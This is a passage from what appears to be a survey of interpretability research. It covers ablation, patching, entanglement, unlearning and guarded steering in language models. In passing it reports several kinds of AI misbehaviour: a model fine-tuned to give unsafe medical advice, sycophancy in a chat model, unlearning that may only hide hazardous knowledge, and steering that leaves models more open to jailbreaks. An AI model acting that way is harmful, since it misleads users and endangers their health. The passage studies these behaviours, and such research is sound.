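| Zeros | 16% | 37% |

In Qwen, one activation from an unrelated problem worked almost as well as activations from the same problem. It can't have supplied the answers, so the model must have computed them from the problem in the prompt once the patch had interrupted the riddle's effect. Even random numbers worked 39% of the time. With only 31 problems, the confidence intervals for the three highest rates overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the sources are equally good.

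The effect still depended on the layer. In a similar test at layer 14 instead of 26, patches from the same problem restored only 13% of answers. A sharp peak in a sweep over layers can therefore show where the model is easy to disrupt without showing that the relevant information is there.

In Llama, by contrast, clean activations from the same problem did much better than random numbers, which suggests that their content mattered. But when the misleading material was a riddle, Llama recovered on 38% of 60 problems with clean activations and 47% with random ones. A donor control that succeeds on one set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the content of the activations matters on others.

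### Ablating the right thing

A researcher must check that they ablated the intended component before asking whether the effect is specific. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports an existing piece of code that failed this check.

Each of the 12 attention heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces its own output. The attention block places these outputs side by side, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate a head, the experimenter must set its section to zero before the mixing. The faulty code attached its hook, the function that intercepts and changes activations, to the output of the whole block, so it zeroed a section of the mixed result instead.

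Suppose there are two heads with outputs 3 and 5, and the matrix produces their sum and their difference.

| Intervention | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5) | (8, −2) |
| Correct ablation of the first head | (0, 5) | (5, −5) |
| Misplaced hook | (3, 5) | (0, −2) |

The misplaced hook removes part of what both heads contributed and leaves another part of both in place.

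Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. The methods had none of their top five heads in common. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so its output would not have revealed the mistake.

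### Floors and ceilings

Huang also wanted to know whether the important heads were specific to copying, and chose addition of numbers from 1 to 20 as the off-target task. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of the additions.

If Huang had used accuracy, any ablation that harmed copying would have appeared to leave arithmetic intact, because arithmetic accuracy was already 0% and couldn't fall. Every head whose ablation harmed copying would then have looked specific to copying. On copying, where accuracy was near its ceiling, the metric could also have failed to show a loss of confidence that left the top answer unchanged.

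Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can rise or fall on both tasks, in nats (natural-logarithm units). A loss of 0.1 nats lowers the probability by about 10%, and a loss of 1 nat lowers it by 63%.

This removes the floor effect, but arithmetic still isn't an ideal comparison. GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so a lower log-probability may only mean that the model has become less likely to write a number there, not that it has lost an ability to add.

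### Selected heads against random heads

Ranking 144 heads always yields a top five, even if their apparent importance is mostly noise. Huang guarded against this by choosing the heads on 100 prompts and testing them on another 100. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.974, which rules out chance as the main explanation. It doesn't rule out general damage, because a head necessary for every task would also rank highly in both halves.

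Ablating the selected heads one at a time lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats on the new prompts, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average loss was 0.029 nats. A further 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, averaged 0.051 nats. None of the random sets matched the selected heads' average loss, and the p-value was 0.001 for both comparisons.

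The same-layer comparison matters because early layers can be unusually important. Three of the five heads were in the first layer and one was in the second. *First Attentions Last* found that, in two larger versions of GPT-2, removing the first attention layer raised perplexity far more than removing any later one. The same-layer comparison shows that the selected heads matter more than other heads in the same layers, but not that they matter more for copying than for other tasks.

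*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* shows how a matched control can help. The researchers ablated small parts of GPT-2 medium that track whether a noun is singular or plural, and performance dropped most when those parts were in the first two MLP blocks. Ablating random parts of the same blocks did less harm in the second block than in the first, so the result for the second block is better evidence of a specific role.

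### Combining the two comparisons

Huang defined specificity as the loss on copying minus the loss on arithmetic, a task the selected heads were not supposed to affect. For these heads, the loss on copying was 0.412 nats and specificity was 0.139 nats, so the loss on arithmetic was 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of the loss on copying.

The same subtraction for the random sets completes a two-by-two comparison.

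| Heads ablated | Loss on copying | Loss on arithmetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| Random sets of five | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Difference | 0.383 | 0.255 | 0.128 |

Comparing the rows shows how much more the selected heads matter than random ones, and comparing the columns shows how much more the ablation harms the target task than the off-target task. Either comparison can mislead by itself. Ablating heads that the whole model relies on will do much more damage than ablating random heads, and ablating any heads will harm a fragile target task more than a robust off-target one. The bottom-right figure, 0.128 nats, combines both comparisons. It is a third of the 0.383 nats by which ablating the selected heads harmed copying more than ablating random ones did.

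Even that third is uncertain. Of the 1,000 random sets, about 8% had a specificity at least as high as the selected heads' 0.139 (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, whatever the outcome. In that run, specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), but the selected heads still had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of control. The data therefore support the claim that these heads affect copying, but don't establish whether the effect is specific to copying. In the first run, the middle 90% of random sets had specificities from −0.130 to 0.163, so a modest real difference would have been hard to detect.

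The result was different in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. Intervening on the selected heads reduced performance by 0.586 nats on copying and only 0.094 on arithmetic. Their specificity of 0.492 was far above the random average of 0.023 (p = 0.001). The test can therefore detect a large specific effect.

The task was designed to exercise induction, but Huang doesn't claim that any of these heads perform it. The three in GPT-2's first layer can't do it alone, since no previous-token heads come before them. Huang used zero ablation throughout, so some of the loss may come from setting the heads' outputs to zero.

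### Circuits that pass one test and fail the other

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) asked the same questions about whole circuits. It tested five models of up to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

They ranked the model's parts on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two ranking methods, relevance patching and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

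They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Their measure of necessity compares the circuit with a matched control, a random set of parts of the same size and kind from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 100%, ablating the control leaves 80% and ablating the circuit leaves 20%, then necessity is 0.6.

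The specificity gap compares the circuit with those of the other five tasks:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A from ablating A's circuit − average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is 2 points. The addition circuit is then hardly more important to addition than the other circuits are on average.

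The table shows necessity and the gap averaged over tasks and models. Reuse is the median share of a single prompt's important parts that belong to the task's circuit.

| Parts and ranking method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
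| Neurons, attribution patching | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The first row shows why a matched control isn't enough. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating random parts, so the circuits passed the necessity test. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The 5.4-point gap in the second row comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. It was close to zero in the other three models.

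The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered less than 5% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt. Most of the important neurons differed from one prompt to the next. These circuits are therefore specific to a task but describe little of how the model performs it. They also failed on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The heads-and-blocks circuits for different tasks had low gaps because they were largely the same circuit. With attribution patching, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined parts. By comparison, the circuits that the two ranking methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%.

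Most of the shared parts were MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% for addition included all 28 MLP blocks, which left none outside the circuit to use in a control. The necessity scores of such circuits may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads.

Addition was also the only task with a clearly specific set of heads and blocks. When Li and Subramani ablated only the parts of the addition circuit that were not in its paired circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, ablating the equivalent parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

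### Shared damage or shared machinery

Zero ablation could have produced the low gaps artificially, by damaging the model so broadly that every task fails whichever circuit the researcher ablates. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments, replacing each activation with its average over corrupted prompts for the task being tested.

| Parts and ranking method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
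|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, attribution patching | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, attribution patching | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

All the gaps grew slightly, as expected if zeros add some general damage, but the contrast between the two kinds of circuit remained. Replacing activations with zeros is therefore not the main reason for the low gaps. Mean-ablating so many components at once can still create an unnatural state, so the check doesn't rule out general damage altogether.

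Li and Subramani treat a lack of specificity as a defect, but they also consider the objection that a model might well develop general operations, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the prompt, and use them for many tasks. A component that performs one of these operations is a real part of the mechanism for each task, and its reuse may even help the model to generalise.

A component that fails a specificity test may still contribute to the behaviour being studied, so not every such component should be discarded. GPT-2's first MLP block probably does contribute to indirect object identification (IOI), because the model can't choose between two names without information about which names they are. But showing that a component does something many behaviours need is weaker than what researchers usually want to claim, and it doesn't identify what the component does. Ablating a shared operation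 and breaking the model in some unrelated way can produce the same losses on every task. Patching between prompts that differ in one feature can help to separate these cases, because a component that carries that feature should move the answer in a predictable direction instead of only making it worse.

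## Entanglement: behaviours that share components

Behaviours are entangled when they use the same components or directions, so changing one behaviour changes the others, and a single ablation can harm several. Entanglement is a property of the network, but how much of it a researcher finds depends on the size of the components examined. Any two behaviours share whole layers, but they may share very few neurons. Li and Subramani's circuits, for example, were barely specific to their tasks when they consisted of heads and MLP blocks, but much more specific when they consisted of neurons. A claim that two behaviours are entangled is therefore incomplete unless the kind of component is specified.

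General damage, by contrast, results from an intervention. Entanglement can cause it, but so can a replacement value that pushes later layers into an unnatural state, even if the behaviours share few components.

Redundancy, where several components support one behaviour, can hide entanglement. Suppose a head contributes to behaviours X and Y, but another component can take over its role in Y. Ablating the head then harms X but not Y, so the head looks specific to X even though it contributes to both.

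Performance on two behaviours can also be correlated even if they share no components. For instance, a model might do worse at both arithmetic and translation on long prompts. That correlation wouldn't show that the tasks share a component, but intervening on the component can test whether they do. Correlations in the training data, however, can lead a model to represent two things together. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, names such correlations as one source of entanglement and gives profession and gender as an example. If most nurses in the training text are women, a model may use overlapping directions for gender and profession, and erasing gender will then remove some information about profession.

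### Five features in two dimensions

The other source they name is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

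Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this work, illustrates the idea with two neurons that store five concepts. If the five concepts point in evenly spaced directions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
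| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 responds to all five features and neuron 2 to four. A later layer can still tell the features apart. It reads each feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry in that feature's row and adding the products. When only C is active, the reading for C is 1 and no other reading exceeds 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out only C.

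This works only if the features rarely occur together. If B and E are both active, their activations add up to (0.62, 0). The readings are then 0.62 for A and 0.19 each for B and E, so the later layer detects A, which is absent, and misses the two features that are present.

Suppose an experimenter erases A by projecting out its direction, which sets neuron 1 to zero. The table shows the result when one feature is active.

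| Active feature | Its reading before | Its reading after | Highest other reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B or E | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| C or D | 1 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Erasing A works as intended, but it also means that when C is active, the reading for C falls below the threshold and the reading for B rises above it. An experimenter who checked only A would count the erasure as a complete success.

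The loss depends on the angle between the two features. Erasing one leaves the other with a reading of:

remaining reading = 1 − (cosine similarity)²

For A and C the cosine similarity is −0.81, which leaves 0.35. Perpendicular features have a similarity of 0, so erasing one doesn't affect the other. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Erasing one feature there can disturb many others, though it may disturb each only slightly.

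### Measuring entanglement

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of something without changing the others. Take a model that knows the country, continent and language of Paris and of Tokyo. A researcher identifies a set of directions that supposedly represent a city's country, and patches their values from a prompt about Tokyo into prompts about Paris. Two scores describe the result:

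- The cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes. Asked for the country of Paris, the patched model should answer "Japan".
- The isolation score is the share of cases in which the other attributes stay the same. The model should still place Paris in Europe and give its language as French.

Neither score means much alone. Overwriting everything the model has computed about Paris would always change the country, but it would also change the continent and the language. Doing nothing would leave every other attribute intact, but it would not change the country. If the final score is the average of the two, both useless interventions get 50%, so a method that scores 60% has separated the attributes only a little.

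A low isolation score shows that the researcher failed to separate the attributes, but they may still be separable. The search might have found poor directions. The model might also compute the continent from the country, in which case a patch to the country should change the continent, even if separate components represent the two.

Avitan and colleagues use a similar pair of measures for erasure. After changing the activations, they train one probe to recover the erased concept and others to recover a set of control concepts. They call what the first probe recovers "target leakage" and the preservation of the control concepts "surgicality". These measures cover only the concepts a researcher thought to include, and Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts at risk are usually unknown. Like other probe results, the measures also don't show whether the model's behaviour changes.

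Researchers can also compare the circuits for different tasks. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 medium uses largely the same attention heads for IOI as for questions about the colours of objects. Such overlap is a sign of entanglement, but its size depends on how researchers selected the circuits, and a head that barely matters to one task counts as much as a head that both tasks need.

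Which behaviours a direction affects can also depend on the strength of the intervention. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, to steer the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a test at one strength can miss effects that appear at another, and that two interventions that each affect only their target may affect other behaviours when combined. They don't show that models normally use one direction for four purposes, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects.

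### Are individual neurons clean?

Many researchers began studying learned features, such as those found by sparse autoencoders, because they believed that neurons are mostly polysemantic. Several results from 2026 suggest that they moved away from neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits are as sparse when described with MLP neurons as when described with sparse autoencoder features.

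Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the circuit that first popularised superposition, but now argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

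According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to mix jobs expanded from one original role. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. The figure also counts poles separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles, even though ablating it by setting it to zero disables both jobs.

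In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic from its activations alone. In both cases it adds the token "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the author of the Gospel.

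This neuron has one clear job, but the model uses it for both facts about hacking and facts about the Bible. A researcher who ablated it to remove a hacking fact could therefore weaken a Bible fact. Even clean neurons can be entangled in this way, because different behaviours may need the same simple operation. The 1% figure doesn't rule this out, since it counts the concepts a neuron adds at the same moment, not the behaviours it serves across different prompts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Ablating the "John" neuron alone might therefore leave both facts intact, in which case redundancy would hide the entanglement.

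How often behaviours share neurons also depends on how many neurons each behaviour needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues grant that some are genuinely polysemantic.

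*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested needed 12% once the count included an expert that is active on every token. These are measurements of sparsity, so they don't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

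If two tokens each needed a random 21.5% of the neurons, about 21.5% of the neurons needed for one would also be needed for the other. This is only a rough estimate of the sharing to expect, because real tokens don't use random sets. The true overlap could be higher or lower. But even if the neurons were clean, behaviours that each used that many would share a considerable number of them.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile clean neurons with superposition. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Superposition in the stream fits GPT-2 small, where each MLP block has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions can't all be perpendicular.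 Two neurons with unrelated functions may overlap in the stream, so erasing a direction there could do more off-target damage than ablating the neuron that writes along it.

### Suppressing a bug until the output breaks

Researchers sometimes infer entanglement from a failed repair. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a bug that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 in some prompt formats but not in others. Sandoval picked the eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 whose activations rose most in a failing format, and tried to remove the bug by suppressing them.

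The design of this experiment is more useful than its result. Sandoval set all eight neurons to the same value and lowered it from 0 to −5 in steps of 0.25. At each step, Sandoval generated 20 answers and recorded the bug rate (the share that call 9.11 bigger) and the incoherence rate (the share that don't directly compare the two numbers). Recording both keeps broken output from being mistaken for a repair. If suppression lowers the bug rate from 100% to 30% but raises the incoherence rate from 0% to 60%, at most 10% of answers can be correct. A successful repair would lower the bug rate while keeping incoherence near zero.

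Sandoval concluded that the bug was "irremediably" entangled with correct reasoning, because the same neurons serve both. The evidence for this is weak. Sandoval describes a control that repeats the sweep with eight random neurons from the same layers, but doesn't report its outcome. The stated settings are deterministic, so 20 generations at each step provide no more evidence than one. One appendix also lists a prompt as the working format, while another lists the same prompt as always failing.

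The sweep also sets neurons to −5, far outside the range of averages the paper reports. Among ten neurons whose values it gives, none averaged above 1.8 or below 0 in either of the two formats compared. Such unnatural values could cause incoherence even if the neurons have nothing to do with comparing numbers.

Sandoval also tried steering the neurons towards their values in the working format. This failed, which Sandoval took as strong evidence of entanglement. But most of the neurons had nearly identical activations in the two formats, so steering changed little. The failure may only mean that these neurons don't carry the difference between the formats.

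In the same paper's main experiment, however, replacing the attention output of layer 10 with its output from a working format corrected the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 in all 1,000 trials, while replacing the whole layer's output produced incoherent text. If this result holds, the bug could be repaired, and it only seemed entangled because the interventions targeted the wrong parts. But the bug appeared in two of the five pairs of numbers tested, and the patch fixed only one of them.

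### Entanglement and the cost of unlearning

Unlearning methods, which train a model to lose one kind of knowledge and keep the rest, offer a better test of whether entanglement causes off-target damage. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found that every unlearning method they tried did worse when the examples to forget and the examples to retain were more entangled in the model's activations. But they varied entanglement by choosing different examples, which might also have been harder to forget for other reasons.

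Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to forget. To separate biology from other topics, they reserved a small subnetwork in each of the 16 layers, made up of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They then used a technique called selective gradient masking, which treats three groups of text differently:

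1. On biology articles, only the subnetwork learns.
2. On a random 10% of other text, the subnetwork is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to do without it.
3. On the remaining 90% of other text, the whole model learns as usual.

The six models were trained with this technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps. To check that it worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over each text sample and measured, in three ways, how far the biology samples lay from the others. More masking separated them further on all three measures. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models effectively form two groups.

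The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting, a 0.4 increase in loss on biology text. The last column shows how many times greater that damage was in the model trained without masking than in the most disentangled models.

| Method | How it works | Ratio of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology text while training on other text | About 4 |
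| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes activations on biology text in random directions and holds other activations in place | About 4 |

All three methods show a difference in the same direction, but the evidence is strongest for gradient ascent. For weight divergence, the standard errors overlapped. RMU did very little damage to any model, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence, so its fourfold difference is between small losses. One of the more entangled RMU models also did about as well as the disentangled group.

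Medicine, chemistry and earth science are a harder test, because they are close to biology and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. On these topics, gradient ascent again damaged the most entangled model about four times as much. Weight divergence ranked the models in the same order, but with less certainty, and RMU produced no clear order.

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes off-target damage worse, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking trains biology into a small subnetwork, so it probably changes where the knowledge is as well as which components it shares. The unlearning methods received no information about the subnetwork, but they might still have benefited from having the relevant weights in one place. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking and used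 their five random seeds only for the unlearning, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

Their measures of entanglement also capture only how far apart two topics lie in the final layer's activations, not how many heads or neurons the topics share. Two well-separated topics could still depend on many of the same neurons.

A higher loss on biology text doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on public models appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Low off-target damage could therefore mean that a method hid the target knowledge, which is easier than erasing it.

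### Training for separable circuits

The masking experiment shows that training can separate two topics chosen in advance. A more general approach is to limit a model's connections. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. This should make circuits easier to trace and give each neuron fewer ways to take part in unrelated computations. But two behaviours could still pass through the same few neurons.

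Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and trains it to perform one behaviour with fewer connections. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour and cut the weakest, up to 30% of them.
2. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output.
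3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour falls by no more than 0.05 and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The tests covered four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one found by the strongest method that leaves the weights unchanged, and on average it had about an eighth as many connections. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

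To check that the condensed circuits carry the behaviour, Senthil Kumar removed each one and compared the result with removing the same number of random connections. The table shows median accuracy.

| Behaviour | Intact | Circuit removed | Random connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeating a sequence (induction) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
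| Completing Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On IOI, where the model chooses between two names, an accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing. The contrast with random connections is large, but it shows only that the circuit is necessary for its own behaviour. Many of Li and Subramani's circuits passed a similar test but were not specific.

After condensing one behaviour, Senthil Kumar also searched the adapted model for the circuits of all four behaviours, without further training. When IOI was the target, its circuit shrank by a median factor of 16, while the circuits for untargeted behaviours stayed the same size. Condensation therefore shrinks the target's circuit without simplifying the whole model.

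Shrinking a circuit doesn't necessarily reduce entanglement. A behaviour could go from 400 connections to 20 and still share all 20 with other behaviours, and a small circuit made of heavily used connections might be more entangled than the large one it replaced. Condensation may even favour such connections, because its limit on perplexity protects parts that matter for general text. That limit also didn't fully carry over to text not used in the procedure, where perplexity rose by a median of 9%, compared with the 5% allowed on the text used for the check.

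Removing the condensed IOI circuit and measuring the other three behaviours would test separability directly. If they degraded less than they did when the original model lost its IOI circuit, the training would have made IOI easier to remove without damaging the others, as well as easier to find.

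## Guards against off-target damage

A guard is a test on off-target behaviours that an intervention must pass before researchers credit its effect to the target behaviour. For example, Senthil Kumar's procedure undid any cut that raised perplexity on other text by more than 5%. Researchers call such tests capability controls, specificity tests or guardrails. "Entanglement guard" is a descriptive label, not a standard term.

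Much of the recent work on guards concerns steering, but the same problems arise with patching and ablation, since all three change activations that other behaviours may depend on.

### Kinds of damage to test for

The most obvious damage is a loss of fluency or general ability. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an eight-billion-parameter Llama model towards an "educational" style cut its accuracy to 24.7%, compared with 66.1% for the control. An intervention can also destroy one unrelated trait while leaving general ability intact, and a test of general knowledge won't reveal that loss. Finally, any disturbance of similar size may have produced the same gain on the target. Random numbers, for example, corrected some of the answers in Tai's maths problems.

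Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that researchers should also test behaviours closely related to the target, and repeat those tests with unusual or hostile prompts. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. The steered models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight had checked general abilities, two had at least partly checked a related behaviour, and none had checked a related behaviour with unusual or hostile prompts.

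### Setting the limit before the search

A guarded search for the components behind a behaviour has four steps:

1. Choose the off-target behaviours to protect, called the battery, and the largest tolerable loss on each.
2. Intervene on each candidate unit separately and rank the units by their effect on the target.
3. Add units to a set one at a time, keeping a unit only if the target improves and every loss in the battery stays within its limit.
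4. Freeze the set and test it as a whole on prompts that played no part in the search.

A researcher has to set the limit on off-target damage before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find a limit that admits a favourite unit. A final test of the selected units together, on new prompts, matters because the effects of several units don't simply add up, and because a search tends to select units that happened to do well on the search prompts.

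Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a similar procedure to choose steering strengths instead of sets of units. The study covered seven behaviours in four models, steered in both directions, for 56 cases in all. Raj protected three multiple-choice benchmarks with a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and accepted a strength only if:

lowest of the three lower confidence bounds on the change in accuracy ≥ −limit

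If the lower bounds for a strength are −0.9, −1.6 and −2.4 points, it passes a 3-point limit but not a 1-point limit, because the lowest bound is −2.4. Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest target effect, froze it and retested it on new data.

| Limit | Cases with an acceptable strength | Target effect held on new data | Benchmarks held on new data | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
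| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest limit, nearly every target effect held up on the retest, but most of the 24 chosen strengths failed the benchmarks. Without the retest, a researcher would have reported all 24 as safe. Some failures on the retest are expected, because picking the strongest acceptable strength favours one that only just passed, and such a strength will fail about half of equally noisy retests.

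### A guarded search for 17 heads

An informal experiment from 2026 applied a guard to activation patching in a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fine-tuning had added a small adapter and left the original weights unchanged. The experimenter ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and patched activations from the original into the fine-tuned one, so the runs differed in the model instead of the prompt. This makes sense only if both models represent information in the same way. As a check, the experimenter compared the two models on questions unrelated to medicine and found that they chose the same next token 83% of the time.

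The model had 1,008 units to search: 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, each with 2,368 neurons. The search narrowed them down as follows:

1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed them, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these alone, score it on multiple-choice medical questions, and keep the units far above the median.
3. Score the survivors on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as an off-target control.
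4. Build up a set greedily, keeping a unit only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19. The experimenter then collected written answers to 36 new medical questions and had a language model rate them without telling it which condition each answer came from.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
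|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Patching the 17 heads restored most of the safe answers, and accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. On the multiple-choice medical questions, the patch raised the preference for the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 logits when 17 random units were patched.

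The experimenter calls the work exploratory and treats its numbers as worked examples. The work used one random seed, and no clinician rated the answers. The search initially ranked units by how much the adapter changed them, but this was a poor guide to their effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.167), so the 808 units that it discarded at the start may have included useful ones.

### How the guard went wrong

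The same experimenter had earlier searched a chat model for units behind sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This search set units to zero instead of patching them. The three units with the largest effects were heads in the first layer. All three passed the science control, so a guard based on science questions alone would have accepted them. But zeroing them cut the model's agreeableness score from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%. The questions had two options, so 51% is close to guessing.

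The experimenter had included other personality traits in the battery, so the search rejected the three heads. It selected 12 other units instead, and removing them lowered sycophancy from 97% to 78% while agreeableness stayed at 99%.

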